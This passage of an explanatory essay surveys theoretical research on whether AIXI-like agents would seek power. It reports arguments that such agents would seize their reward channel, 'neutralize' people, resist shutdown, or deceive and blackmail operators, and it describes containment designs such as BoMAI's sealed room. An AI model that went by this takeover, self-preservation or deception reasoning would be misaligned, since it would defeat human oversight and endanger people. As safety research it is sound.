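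Beyond this special case, Ring and Orseau say that real-world reward-maximisers with access to a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and that it is reasonable to assume a learning agent would do the same in the limit. They don't prove either claim. They present most of the paper's results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs.

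The restriction to two forms of code is essential. Suppose the environment could also replace the agent with a third program that keeps the box reporting 1. The survival agent would resist because its original code would be gone, but the reward-maximiser would have no reason to resist, since the reward would continue. In general, the reward-maximiser protects whatever keeps its reward high, which includes its own code only if nothing else would keep the reward high.

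An agent that cares only about survival doesn't necessarily gather resources. Ring and Orseau argue that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action deletes the agent's code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never tries that action again, even if the action has since become harmless and useful. They also suggest that the goal-seeking agent might reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Eliminating threats may require a lot of power, but hiding may require very little, and conspicuous equipment could make it fail. The survival argument therefore gives AIXI a reason to seek safety but doesn't show that power is the best way to get it.

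### From securing reward to seeking power

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue this about AIXI itself in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. By "power" they mean a position that makes arbitrary goals easier to achieve.

1. If a program can simulate the world, one of AIXI's candidate environments is a world in which its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer.
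2. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs.
3. If AIXI then has some way of taking over the world and setting its own reward to the maximum, it will find that way and use it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter include "neutralizing" people in the takeover, because people could otherwise interfere with the reward later. They consider this correct behaviour for a reward-maximiser, not a malfunction. They also argue that no designer could close every loophole if the agent can overpower its operators. This differs from the collected examples of AI systems exploiting badly designed rewards, where one can always blame a careless designer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the problem to training a bear cub with fish, which may stop working once the cub is an adult grizzly that understands its own strength.

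The argument appears in the introduction to the 2021 paper. The paper's theorems don't prove that AIXI would seek power, because they concern a different agent that was designed to lack this incentive. The third step also applies only if a successful plan exists.

The second step needs more support than it seems to, because a true hypothesis can't dominate rivals that fit the evidence equally well. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, which is about the 2022 paper behind the camera example, Cohen explains the difficulty by adding a screen for the camera to read. The screen shows a number for how good the world is, and the camera sends that number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which reward equals the number on the screen, or a "proximal" model, in which reward equals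 the number the camera reads. Both models fit perfectly as long as nothing has come between the screen and the camera.

AIXI can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera to test whether its reward depends on the screen itself or on what the camera sees. If the reward matches the paper, AIXI discards every program in which the screen determines the reward. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees.

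AIXI runs this test only if it expects to gain from it. Suppose there are only two candidate models, and the shortest proximal program is 20 bits longer than the shortest distal one. The odds against the proximal model are then 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The agent currently earns 0.5 per step and gives up one step's reward to run the test. If the proximal model is correct, the agent can safely earn 1 in every later step, a gain of 0.5 per step. The test is then worthwhile only if the agent has more than about a million steps left. If the two models were equally likely, it would be worthwhile with three steps left.

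An operator might try to make the proximal model less likely by covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button to show that those readings don't count. Cohen answers that the proximal model can account for this by adding an exception, so that reward equals the camera's reading unless someone has pressed the button. The exception makes the program longer and so reduces its weight, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether such methods could reduce it enough.

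### Competing with people for energy

The camera example ended with people competing against the agent for energy they need for things like growing food. In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions under which he expects people to lose. AIXI's definition guarantees only some of those assumptions.

| Assumption about the agent | Does AIXI's definition guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| It thinks of possible sources of its reward at least as well as people do | Yes, because it considers every program |
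| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Yes, because its planning includes the value of information |
| It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model | No, because the bias depends on program lengths |
| It can test the proximal model cheaply | No, because the cost depends on the environment and the horizon |
| Some course of action open to it would let it take over the world | No, because this depends on the world and on the actions available |
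| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | No, because it may have learned too little about them |

Cohen gives an example where the assumption about bias fails. For a program that only plays chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves Earth, a computer and a memory cell recording the result. The program would also have trouble testing the longer explanation, because it can only move pieces. The argument is stronger for an agent that has to understand computers and cameras to do its job, because it needs little extra information to describe the camera's role in the reward.

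For the question of resources, the most important assumption is that some plan for takeover exists. AIXI chooses the best available plan, but its optimality doesn't guarantee that any available plan leads to takeover. An agent that can only print text nobody reads can't seize a power station, however well it reasons. Cohen thinks that a rich enough set of actions probably includes a route to power. This is a judgement about the physical world and human institutions, so the mathematics of AIXI can't confirm it.

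Cohen doubts that other advanced agents could stop the takeover, because a guard that also maximises reward would accept an offer of maximum reward for ever in return for not interfering. Two equally strong agents could likewise share a system for deflecting comets and protect both rewards. The interviewers suggest preventing such a bargain by giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen considers that arrangement unstable, since either agent might gain a small advantage and then win. He compares the contest to one between two basketball players, but admits that he has no real justification for this picture.

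### Would a contented agent be harmless?

One might expect a wireheading agent to leave everyone alone, because it already gets the highest reward it can and has nothing more to gain.

This objection is correct in the first stage of Ring and Orseau's model. Once the agent is certain that it has a permanent box, it receives 1 in every step whatever it does in the inner environment, so all its ordinary actions are equally good. Ring and Orseau break ties alphabetically, so the agent would take the first action in that order. That action might be harmful, but the agent would have no reason to gather resources or defeat anyone.

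The objection fails once something can interrupt the reward. AIXI maximises total reward up to its horizon, so full reward today doesn't make it indifferent to tomorrow. In the interview, Cohen considers an agent that only sets the memory cell holding its reward to the maximum. The agent would predict that people would notice and shut it down the next day, so it would get more long-term reward by securing the computer as well. Wireheading wouldn't impair its ability to do so. Ring and Orseau observe that their reward-maximiser, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information while using the box. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, however, have to replace their view of the world with invented observations, so they may miss an approaching danger.

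The agent might be able to make itself content by altering its code or memory so that it no longer worried about the future. Cohen replies that no model consistent with the agent's past would predict more reward from doing this. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes more generally that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of each change and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent would foresee that it might leave the reward channel unguarded once it stopped worrying, and would reject the change if that lowered the reward it expected.

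Some wireheading agents could still be harmless, since Cohen's claim covers only long-term planners capable of taking over the world. He expects people to shut down a less advanced agent if it does anything that looks bad, so such an agent might behave well while it waits for a better opportunity.

The need to guard the channel also doesn't show how much reward the agent would give up to guard it. Cohen says that an agent would raise its chance of receiving maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ if it could, for instance by preparing for a comet. The improvement is worth 9 × 10⁻⁷ of a million years of reward, or about eleven months. The agent would make the improvement if it had to give up less reward than that, but it would refuse if the attempt carried a risk of more than about one in 1.1 million of ending the reward for good. Cohen makes a similar point when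 he says that an agent in such a secure position would avoid tampering with its own computer because something might go wrong.

The weakest of the three claims about resources still holds once AIXI controls its reward: it has some reason to gather resources if something could still interrupt the reward and resources would make this less likely. The claim that this reason outweighs the reasons against it holds only for an agent in a strong position. After wireheading, AIXI gives up no reward by gathering resources, but it could still provoke people or break something, and that danger may be enough to deter an agent that could lose.

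Guarding its reward would not be enough to make an agent seek unlimited resources. The gains from additional resources diminish, so the agent would keep expanding only if expansion became almost free of risk. That might happen once the agent had defeated everyone who could oppose it, but neither the survival argument nor the argument about power shows that AIXI would reach that point.

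## Can an agent be as general as AIXI without seeking power?

AIXI is extremely general because it considers every computable environment. It also values only reward, counts that reward over a long horizon, and may be able to influence the people and machines that supply it. Generality alone does not explain AIXI's reason to seek power, because researchers have designed agents that are about as general but differ from AIXI in other ways, and most of these have less reason to seek power or none.

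### An agent in a sealed room

The most developed example is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter presented it as an exception to instrumental convergence in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their 2021 paper gives a fuller version and also contains the argument that AIXI would seek power.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI tries to maximise reward only for the current episode. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 reward for every remaining step.

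BoMAI can affect the outside world only through its operator, and only after the operator leaves the room. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so nothing that happens outside can raise them.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step and could persuade its operator to leave and help it take over the world. The takeover would take 1,000 steps without reward and then bring a reward of 1 per step, while a failed attempt would bring nothing. With 10,000 steps left, AIXI would earn 9,000 if the takeover succeeded and 6,000 if it didn't try, so it would try if its chance of success were above two thirds. BoMAI, 40 steps into a 100-step episode, would lose the 36 points it still expects to earn and gain nothing even if success were certain, because the episode would end before the takeover brought any reward.

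The design needs both the short episodes and the room. Without the room, BoMAI might get someone outside to alter its reward before the episode ended. Without the short episodes, it could accept the loss of 36 points to earn more in later episodes.

The room Cohen and colleagues propose is a glass box surrounded by two near-vacuums, two layers of concrete and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises unexpectedly, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. The researchers think a nation or a large company could afford to build the room.

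### Making the agent believe in the box

Even if power in the outside world is useless to BoMAI, BoMAI has to learn this, and it could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and BoMAI might model its reward as whatever that cell eventually contains. Under that model, an operator could raise the reward after leaving the room by starting some process that alters the cell. As with AIXI and the camera, this model and the correct one both fit the evidence perfectly as long as nobody has tampered with anything.

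Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. They represent each possible environment as a program with limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Each extra unit of memory available during an episode multiplies the program's starting weight by a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.1, a program that needs 20 more units than another starts with 10⁻²⁰ times its weight, other things being equal.

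A program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and updating it afterwards. This loses no accuracy, because nothing outside can affect a sealed room. A program in which the current reward depends on later events outside has to compute those events during the episode, which should take more memory. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable program and plans with only that one, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. If the outside world is frozen in that program, BoMAI expects no gain from interfering with the outside world.

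BoMAI also has a human mentor, separate from the operator, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. The mentor takes over with a probability proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain about the world and the mentor's behaviour, capped at 1. BoMAI therefore doesn't have to try unfamiliar actions at random, which could be disastrous.

### What the theorems establish

Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the rewards in an episode don't depend on anything that BoMAI's actions in that episode could have changed outside the room. An agent that plans with a benign model is "unambitious" in their sense.

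| Result | Content | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration | The squares of the mentor's probabilities of taking over have a finite expected sum | BoMAI's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and has finite entropy (average uncertainty) |
| Accurate prediction | BoMAI's predictions approach the true probabilities, both for its own behaviour and for the mentor's | The same |
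| Human-level intelligence | In the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's | The same |
| Eventual benignity | The probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe | Also, every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one |

Under the exploration result, the mentor may keep taking over forever, but less and less often. For example, if the probability of a takeover in episode i were 1/i, the mentor would control about 14 of the first million episodes.

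The proof of eventual benignity combines three facts:

1. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as anyone likes about what will happen under BoMAI's own policy.
2. With a severe enough penalty, the chosen model eventually uses no more memory than the true model, with a probability close to 1.
3. By assumption, any model that is this accurate but not benign uses more memory than the true one, so the chosen model must be benign.

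The argument depends mostly on the assumption in the third step. It rules out a model that saves memory by describing the room slightly less exactly and uses that memory to track the outside world. Cohen and colleagues find the assumption intuitive but don't derive it from anything more basic.

They looked for evidence in a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for learning agents. For each of ten tasks, they found the smallest neural network that performed above the median. They then compared the width of its widest hidden layer, a rough measure of memory, with the number of variables describing the task's state. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks. The width was 8 for a pendulum task with 3 variables and 1,600 for the hardest walking task, which had 24 variables. An easier walking task also had 24 variables but needed a width of only 400.

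This is weak evidence for the assumption, because a network can perform a task well without containing a model of it, and because the ten tasks differ in difficulty as well as size. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest a better test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

### Before the limit, and outside the room

"Asymptotically unambitious" means that BoMAI probably becomes unambitious at some point and stays so, but the theorem doesn't specify when. Until then, BoMAI may plan with a model in which the outside world matters, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons not to worry. They expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this repeatedly. It should take much longer to learn enough detail about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to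 form an elaborate plan for it. This is plausible, but no theorem guarantees that BoMAI will learn these things in that order.

An unambitious agent may still give bad advice. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues consider deception manageable, because people who discover a faulty answer can return with more knowledge and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. They worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it wouldn't care whether the damage then occurred. They reply that the operator could defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, but this works only if the operator knows which actions to avoid. BoMAI has no reason either to hide a harmful step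 in a plan it presents as helpful or to remove one that is already there.

The design also prevents BoMAI from running a factory or managing a project that lasts for years, because it can only produce text that a person judges before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues have proved only that it will at least match its mentor, but they suspect that its reward would still far exceed a human's, since it could learn everything its observations make it possible to learn. They suggest that, given enough data on cancer, it might propose groundbreaking research.

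BoMAI is therefore as general as AIXI in the range of worlds it can learn about, but removing the incentive to seek power narrows the range of tasks it can perform. AIXI would do better in an environment that rewards only patience over many episodes. The Legg-Hutter score counts reward over an agent's whole existence, so by that measure BoMAI is less intelligent than AIXI. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far more computation than anyone could supply.

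### Agents that seek knowledge

An unboxed agent with a long horizon might still have little reason to seek power if it valued something other than reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, without a teacher or reward. It considers the same range of environments as AIXI, but nobody can give it a task.

There are two main versions. The entropy-seeking agent values observations that it considered improbable. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) defines its utility as −log ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability the agent's prior gave the history h. The information-seeking agent values reducing its uncertainty about which environment it is in. In a deterministic environment, the two are roughly equivalent.

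In such an environment, the total that either agent can learn has a ceiling. Suppose that the true environment is a program of L bits, with a starting weight of 2 to the power −L. This program never makes a wrong prediction, so it always remains among the candidates. The prior's probability for the actual history therefore never falls below that program's weight, which gives

$$\xi(h)\ge 2^{-L},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad-\log_2\xi(h)\le L.$$

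The agent learns at most L bits, however long it lives and however many experiments it performs. If L is 10, for example, it can make at most ten observations that each eliminate half the remaining weight. After ten such observations, only the true program's weight is left, and no observation can eliminate it. BoMAI's exploration result uses the same idea, that an agent that starts with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn.

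A knowledge-seeker that has learned 9 of the 10 bits it can learn has at most one more to gain, however long it expects to live, whereas AIXI's possible reward grows with its horizon.

However, the agent doesn't know L, so it may expect to learn far more than the bound allows. Under the universal prior, the amount it expects to learn over an unlimited future is infinite, because longer programs offer more to learn and their weights don't shrink fast enough to offset this. A finite horizon avoids this problem, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines both agents with one. Over a fixed horizon, the information the agent expects to gain falls towards zero as it learns.

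The agent might still want resources for experiments. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and can learn 20 bits with its present equipment, at one bit per step. A telescope that takes 200 steps to build would reveal another 100 bits at the same rate. Building the telescope first delays the 20 bits but doesn't lose them, so the agent's total rises from 20 to 120. A reward-maximiser that earned 1 point per step would lose 200 points during construction. The knowledge-seeker may therefore be more willing to build equipment, although a second identical telescope would teach it nothing new.

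A knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect itself. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that such an agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Being switched off would also end its learning, so it might resist people who planned to switch it off. Once it has learned nearly everything, all it has left to do is reduce whatever small uncertainty remains. If acquiring more equipment had no downside, it might keep doing so in the hope of learning a fraction of a bit more. A limit on how much there is to learn may therefore not stop it from acquiring resources, for the same reason that a limit on reward may not.

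Chance events make the entropy-seeking agent more troublesome. If a device produces eight random bits per step, the agent can gain eight bits per step by watching it, without limit. *AIXIjs* describes how a rich enough source of noise can trap this agent and stop it exploring. The agent would then have much the same reason to guard the noise source as AIXI has to guard its reward channel. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent avoids this because it doesn't count noise as information. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

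### Agents that don't tamper with their reward

Tom Everitt and colleagues still let people choose the agent's goal, but change how the agent evaluates its plans. One design in their 2019 work on reward tampering resembles the agent in *Embedded Agency* in that it scores every plan with its current reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into rewards.

Suppose an agent earns one point for every crate it stores. It could store 10 crates, or store the same 10 and rewrite its reward rule to award 1,000 points per crate. If it cares about the rewards it will receive, rewriting the rule raises its total from 10 to 10,000. If it scores both plans by its current rule, each is worth 10 points, so it has no reason to change the rule.

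This agent might still resist people who wanted to change its rule, because it would later store fewer crates under a different rule. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if its current rule will always apply, which removes the incentive to defend the rule. In an earlier design by Everitt and Hutter, the agent treats rewards as evidence about what people value and is not allowed to take actions that would distort this evidence.

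An agent with one of these designs still has ordinary reasons to want resources. A bigger warehouse and more forklifts would let it store more crates, and the rule sets no limit on how many it should store. An agent that can't be satisfied by a faked reward may even have more use for the real materials. So these designs remove the argument from control of the reward channel, but Omohundro's argument still applies.

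Proving that an agent has no incentive to tamper also requires an assumption about what it believes. Everitt and colleagues represent incentives with diagrams of which events can cause which others. Cohen and colleagues draw one for BoMAI, with no route from the outside world to the current episode's reward. They warn that this isn't enough to conclude that the agent will behave well, because it might believe in a route that the diagram lacks, such as one through the memory cell.

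### Planning for the worst

An agent may avoid seizing power even if it values reward, has a long horizon and isn't in a box. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a "pessimistic" agent that differs from AIXI only in how it handles uncertainty and in asking a mentor for help. The agent collects environments, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those environments.

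In the earlier example of two programs, AIXI expanded because program A, in which expanding earned reward, had 8/9 of the weight. With β at 80 per cent, the pessimistic agent considers only A and also expands. At 95 per cent it must also consider B, in which expanding earns nothing, so it does not expand.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent lets a mentor choose its next action when its own worst-case value is zero, or when a random sample from its beliefs suggests that the mentor could do considerably better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive minimum.

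Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens, and then gives no reward for ever. While E hasn't happened, no evidence can count against this imagined environment more than against the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always includes it among the environments it considers, so any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

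$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where w is the starting weight of the true environment and c_E is the weight of the imagined environment relative to it.

The designers don't need to know what E is or how to describe it, but a program must be able to recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem could cover the first time an agent takes over a power grid, and it could also limit gradual acquisition of resources. If the agent has never held more than 1,000 units of resources, exceeding 1,000 would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave that step to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also prove, as a corollary, that causing such an event is probably of no instrumental use to the agent.

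The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose that w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, c_E is 2⁻²⁰, and the designers will accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. Then 1 − β has to be less than about 10⁻³⁸. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. If this raised w to one half, 1 − β could be about five in a billion. Events that take a long program to describe tend to have a smaller c_E, so they require more pessimism.

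The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Both actions are familiar, so pessimism doesn't stop the agent from preferring the better one. But the safety theorem applies equally to unprecedented events that people would welcome. An agent pessimistic enough to leave the first takeover of a power grid to its mentor might do the same with the first cure for a disease.

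## How much does AIXI's behaviour depend on its starting beliefs?

"AIXI" refers to a family of agents, one for each reference machine. They all use the same formula but give the candidate environments different starting weights. In the two-program example, one bit of program length was enough to change AIXI's choice.

Any universal machine can run another machine's programs by using an interpreter, a translation program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most the length of an interpreter. Genewein and colleagues note that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit for this reason, but that it may matter in practice.

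For prediction, changing the machine changes the limit on total error only by a fixed amount, because that limit depends on the length of the shortest program for the true environment. But a predictor sees the next bit even if it guessed wrong, while an agent sees only what follows the action it took. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Laurent Orseau attributed the new difficulties with AIXI to this difference. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI can have no guarantee like the one for prediction.

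### The dogmatic prior

The main construction is a "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI follow a policy π that someone has picked in advance. This can be almost any policy that a program can carry out.

The dogmatic prior combines an ordinary universal prior, ξ, with one extra environment. This environment behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The dogmatic prior gives this environment 1/(1 + ε) of the weight and leaves ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, where ε is a small number above zero. It still counts as a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight.

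The theorem has a condition. Measure value on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full reward for ever. If the agent has followed π so far, and ξ puts the value of continuing with π above ε, then the next step of π is the only best action. The proof compares two values:

$$\text{value of following }\pi\;\ge\;V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)\;>\;\varepsilon\;>\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\;\ge\;\text{value of deviating}$$

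The agent loses nothing by following π, because both parts of the prior predict the same rewards if it does. If it deviates, it gets nothing in the hell environment and at most 1 under the rest of the prior, which has only ε/(1 + ε) of the weight. With ε at 0.1, hell has 10/11 of the weight and deviating is worth at most 0.091. The agent therefore sticks to any policy it expects to earn more than a tenth of the maximum.

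Experience doesn't correct this, because the hell environment and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π. Hell therefore still has 10/11 of the weight after a million steps. A single deviation followed by any reward above zero would permanently rule out the hell environment, but the agent never deviates because it expects too little reward from doing so. AIXI does learn the true value of what it actually does, but it may never learn the value of the alternatives.

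If the expected value of π drops below ε, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may deviate from π because it has little value left to lose. A smaller ε keeps the agent following π at lower expected values.

In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π then does worse than random guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ itself, by pairing each environment with its own hellish counterpart.

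For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which every policy is equally good. Suppose the agent has two actions and lives for m steps. The new machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps one of the agent's actions for the other. All keys have the same length, so they have the same weight. Whatever the agent does, the environment in effect receives a random string of actions, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

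### What this means for resources

To apply the theorem to resources, let π be "never expand" in one case and "expand at every opportunity" in another. Suppose these are the agent's only two options, and that under the ordinary prior never expanding has a value of 0.5 and expanding has a value of 0.7. ε is again 0.1.

| Prior | Value of staying | Value of expanding | What AIXI does |
|---|---|---|---|
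| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.7 | Expands |
| Dogmatic about staying | 0.5 | 0.064 | Stays |
| Dogmatic about expanding | 0.045 | 0.7 | Expands |

If expanding were worth only 0.3, the ordinary agent would stay, but the agent in the last row would still expand, since 0.3 is above 0.045. It would keep expanding as long as it expected to earn more than 0.1, even though staying would bring more reward. So with the same formula, rewards and evidence, AIXI can stay put forever or never stop expanding, depending on which universal prior it starts with.

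The argument that AIXI would seize its reward channel has the same weakness. It relies on AIXI testing whether its reward depends on the screen or on the camera. An AIXI that is dogmatic about leaving the camera alone would never hold up the piece of paper to run that test.

Leike and Hutter's result means that "AIXI would seek resources" can't follow from AIXI's definition alone. Anyone who makes the claim also needs to assume something about the reference machine or the agent's history. The result doesn't show that a typical AIXI is passive, because Leike and Hutter prove that bad priors exist, not that they are common, and someone has to build the chosen policy into the reference machine.

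### What is left of AIXI's optimality

These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that gives the policy full reward and the rival none forever after the first point where they act differently. The rival therefore can't do at least as well in every environment.

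The Legg-Hutter score is little better, because it also uses a reference machine. AIXI gets the top score only if it uses the same machine as the score. One can rig the score against a particular AIXI by choosing a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and every other action leads to full reward for ever. This AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes. Genewein and colleagues' narrower claim, that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior, still holds.

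AIXI's starting beliefs can still matter in the long run. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its value approaches the best value still achievable from the agent's current situation. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard for computable environments. Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets it, because such agents eventually stop exploring.

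*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example in which nothing is wrong with the prior. A safe action always earns 0.5. A risky action either always earns 0, or earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of one half to the risky action always earning 0 and spreads the rest over the possible steps, with less weight on later ones. It discounts rewards by 10 per cent per step.

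At the start, trying the risky action once and then playing safe if it fails is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from playing safe throughout. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability of "never" becomes 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never makes one. If the risky action starts to give reward at step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of its life. If the risky action represents an attempt to expand, AIXI could give up on expansion after some early failures in a world where expansion would later have brought more reward.

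### Natural machines, and who might live in their programs

One could object that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and hope their results will help in finding a natural one, but "natural" is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rate universal machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, which would have singled out some as simpler overall, but such ratings turned out not to exist.

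Another proposal is to accept only machines that can exchange programs with some standard machine through short interpreters. This raises the same question about how to choose the standard machine. The rule can also still admit the dogmatic machine, because the interpreters in both directions can be short. Leike and Hutter estimate that the interpreter that runs ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine needs only about 4 bits when ε is 0.1, and 20 bits when ε is one in a million. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain the policy π, but a policy such as "do nothing" is very short. A 4-bit difference that would barely affect a predictor's performance can determine every action AIXI takes.

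A natural machine might have a different problem. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised it, and the essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops it. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of them. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and arrange for their universe to produce output that matches that person's observations. Once the program simulating their universe had gained enough weight, they could change the output to influence a decision. If such programs dominated the prior, AIXI's behaviour would partly reflect what those beings wanted, and it would be very hard to predict how strongly AIXI would seek resources.

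The main reply, in the LessWrong discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the simulated beings have far less computing power than it takes to use the prior, so the argument works only if they can still understand the prior well enough to manipulate it. A commenter answers that such gaps between understanding something and being able to run it are very common, since nearly every problem has many algorithms with very different levels of efficiency. That seems right as a general point, but it doesn't show that beings inside a program could predict the particular decision they wanted to influence.

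The number of times they could succeed is also limited, because a program loses its weight once its output turns out to be false. This limit protects a predictor more than an agent, which may not survive the first mistake.

### Experience and exploration

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy for dependence on the prior may be to gather as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. Whether this helps against a dogmatic prior depends on the kind of data. Watching other agents deviate from π would not help, because the hell environment punishes only this agent. If a teacher chose the agent's own actions for a while, the first harmless deviation would rule out the hell environment. But another environment might punish deviations only after the teaching ended. The teaching would provide no evidence against that environment,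 so a machine that gave it enough prior weight would still produce a dogmatic agent.

The alternative is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that picks one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment until it reaches its effective horizon, the point beyond which its discounted rewards hardly count, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in eleven would come from the ordinary part. Eventually the agent would draw an environment whose best policy departs from π, follow that policy, and find that there is no hell.

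Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment it considers, whatever weights it started with. Lattimore and Hutter had earlier proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discount function is computable. Their proof doesn't cover policies that act partly at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent with such a policy, called Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from exploring.

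Exploration can be wasteful even where it is safe. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm of a gambling machine pays slightly less than 1, another pays 1, and many others pay nothing. If the first arm pays 0.99 and there are 100 others, an agent that always pulls the first arm gets one point less over 100 steps than it would from the best arm. The sampling agent loses about 50 points while it searches for the best arm.

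### The price of trying everything

The larger problem is that some mistakes are permanent. An agent caught in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal, because by then no action would do any better. Leike and colleagues concede that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, "because they might contain hidden ...".

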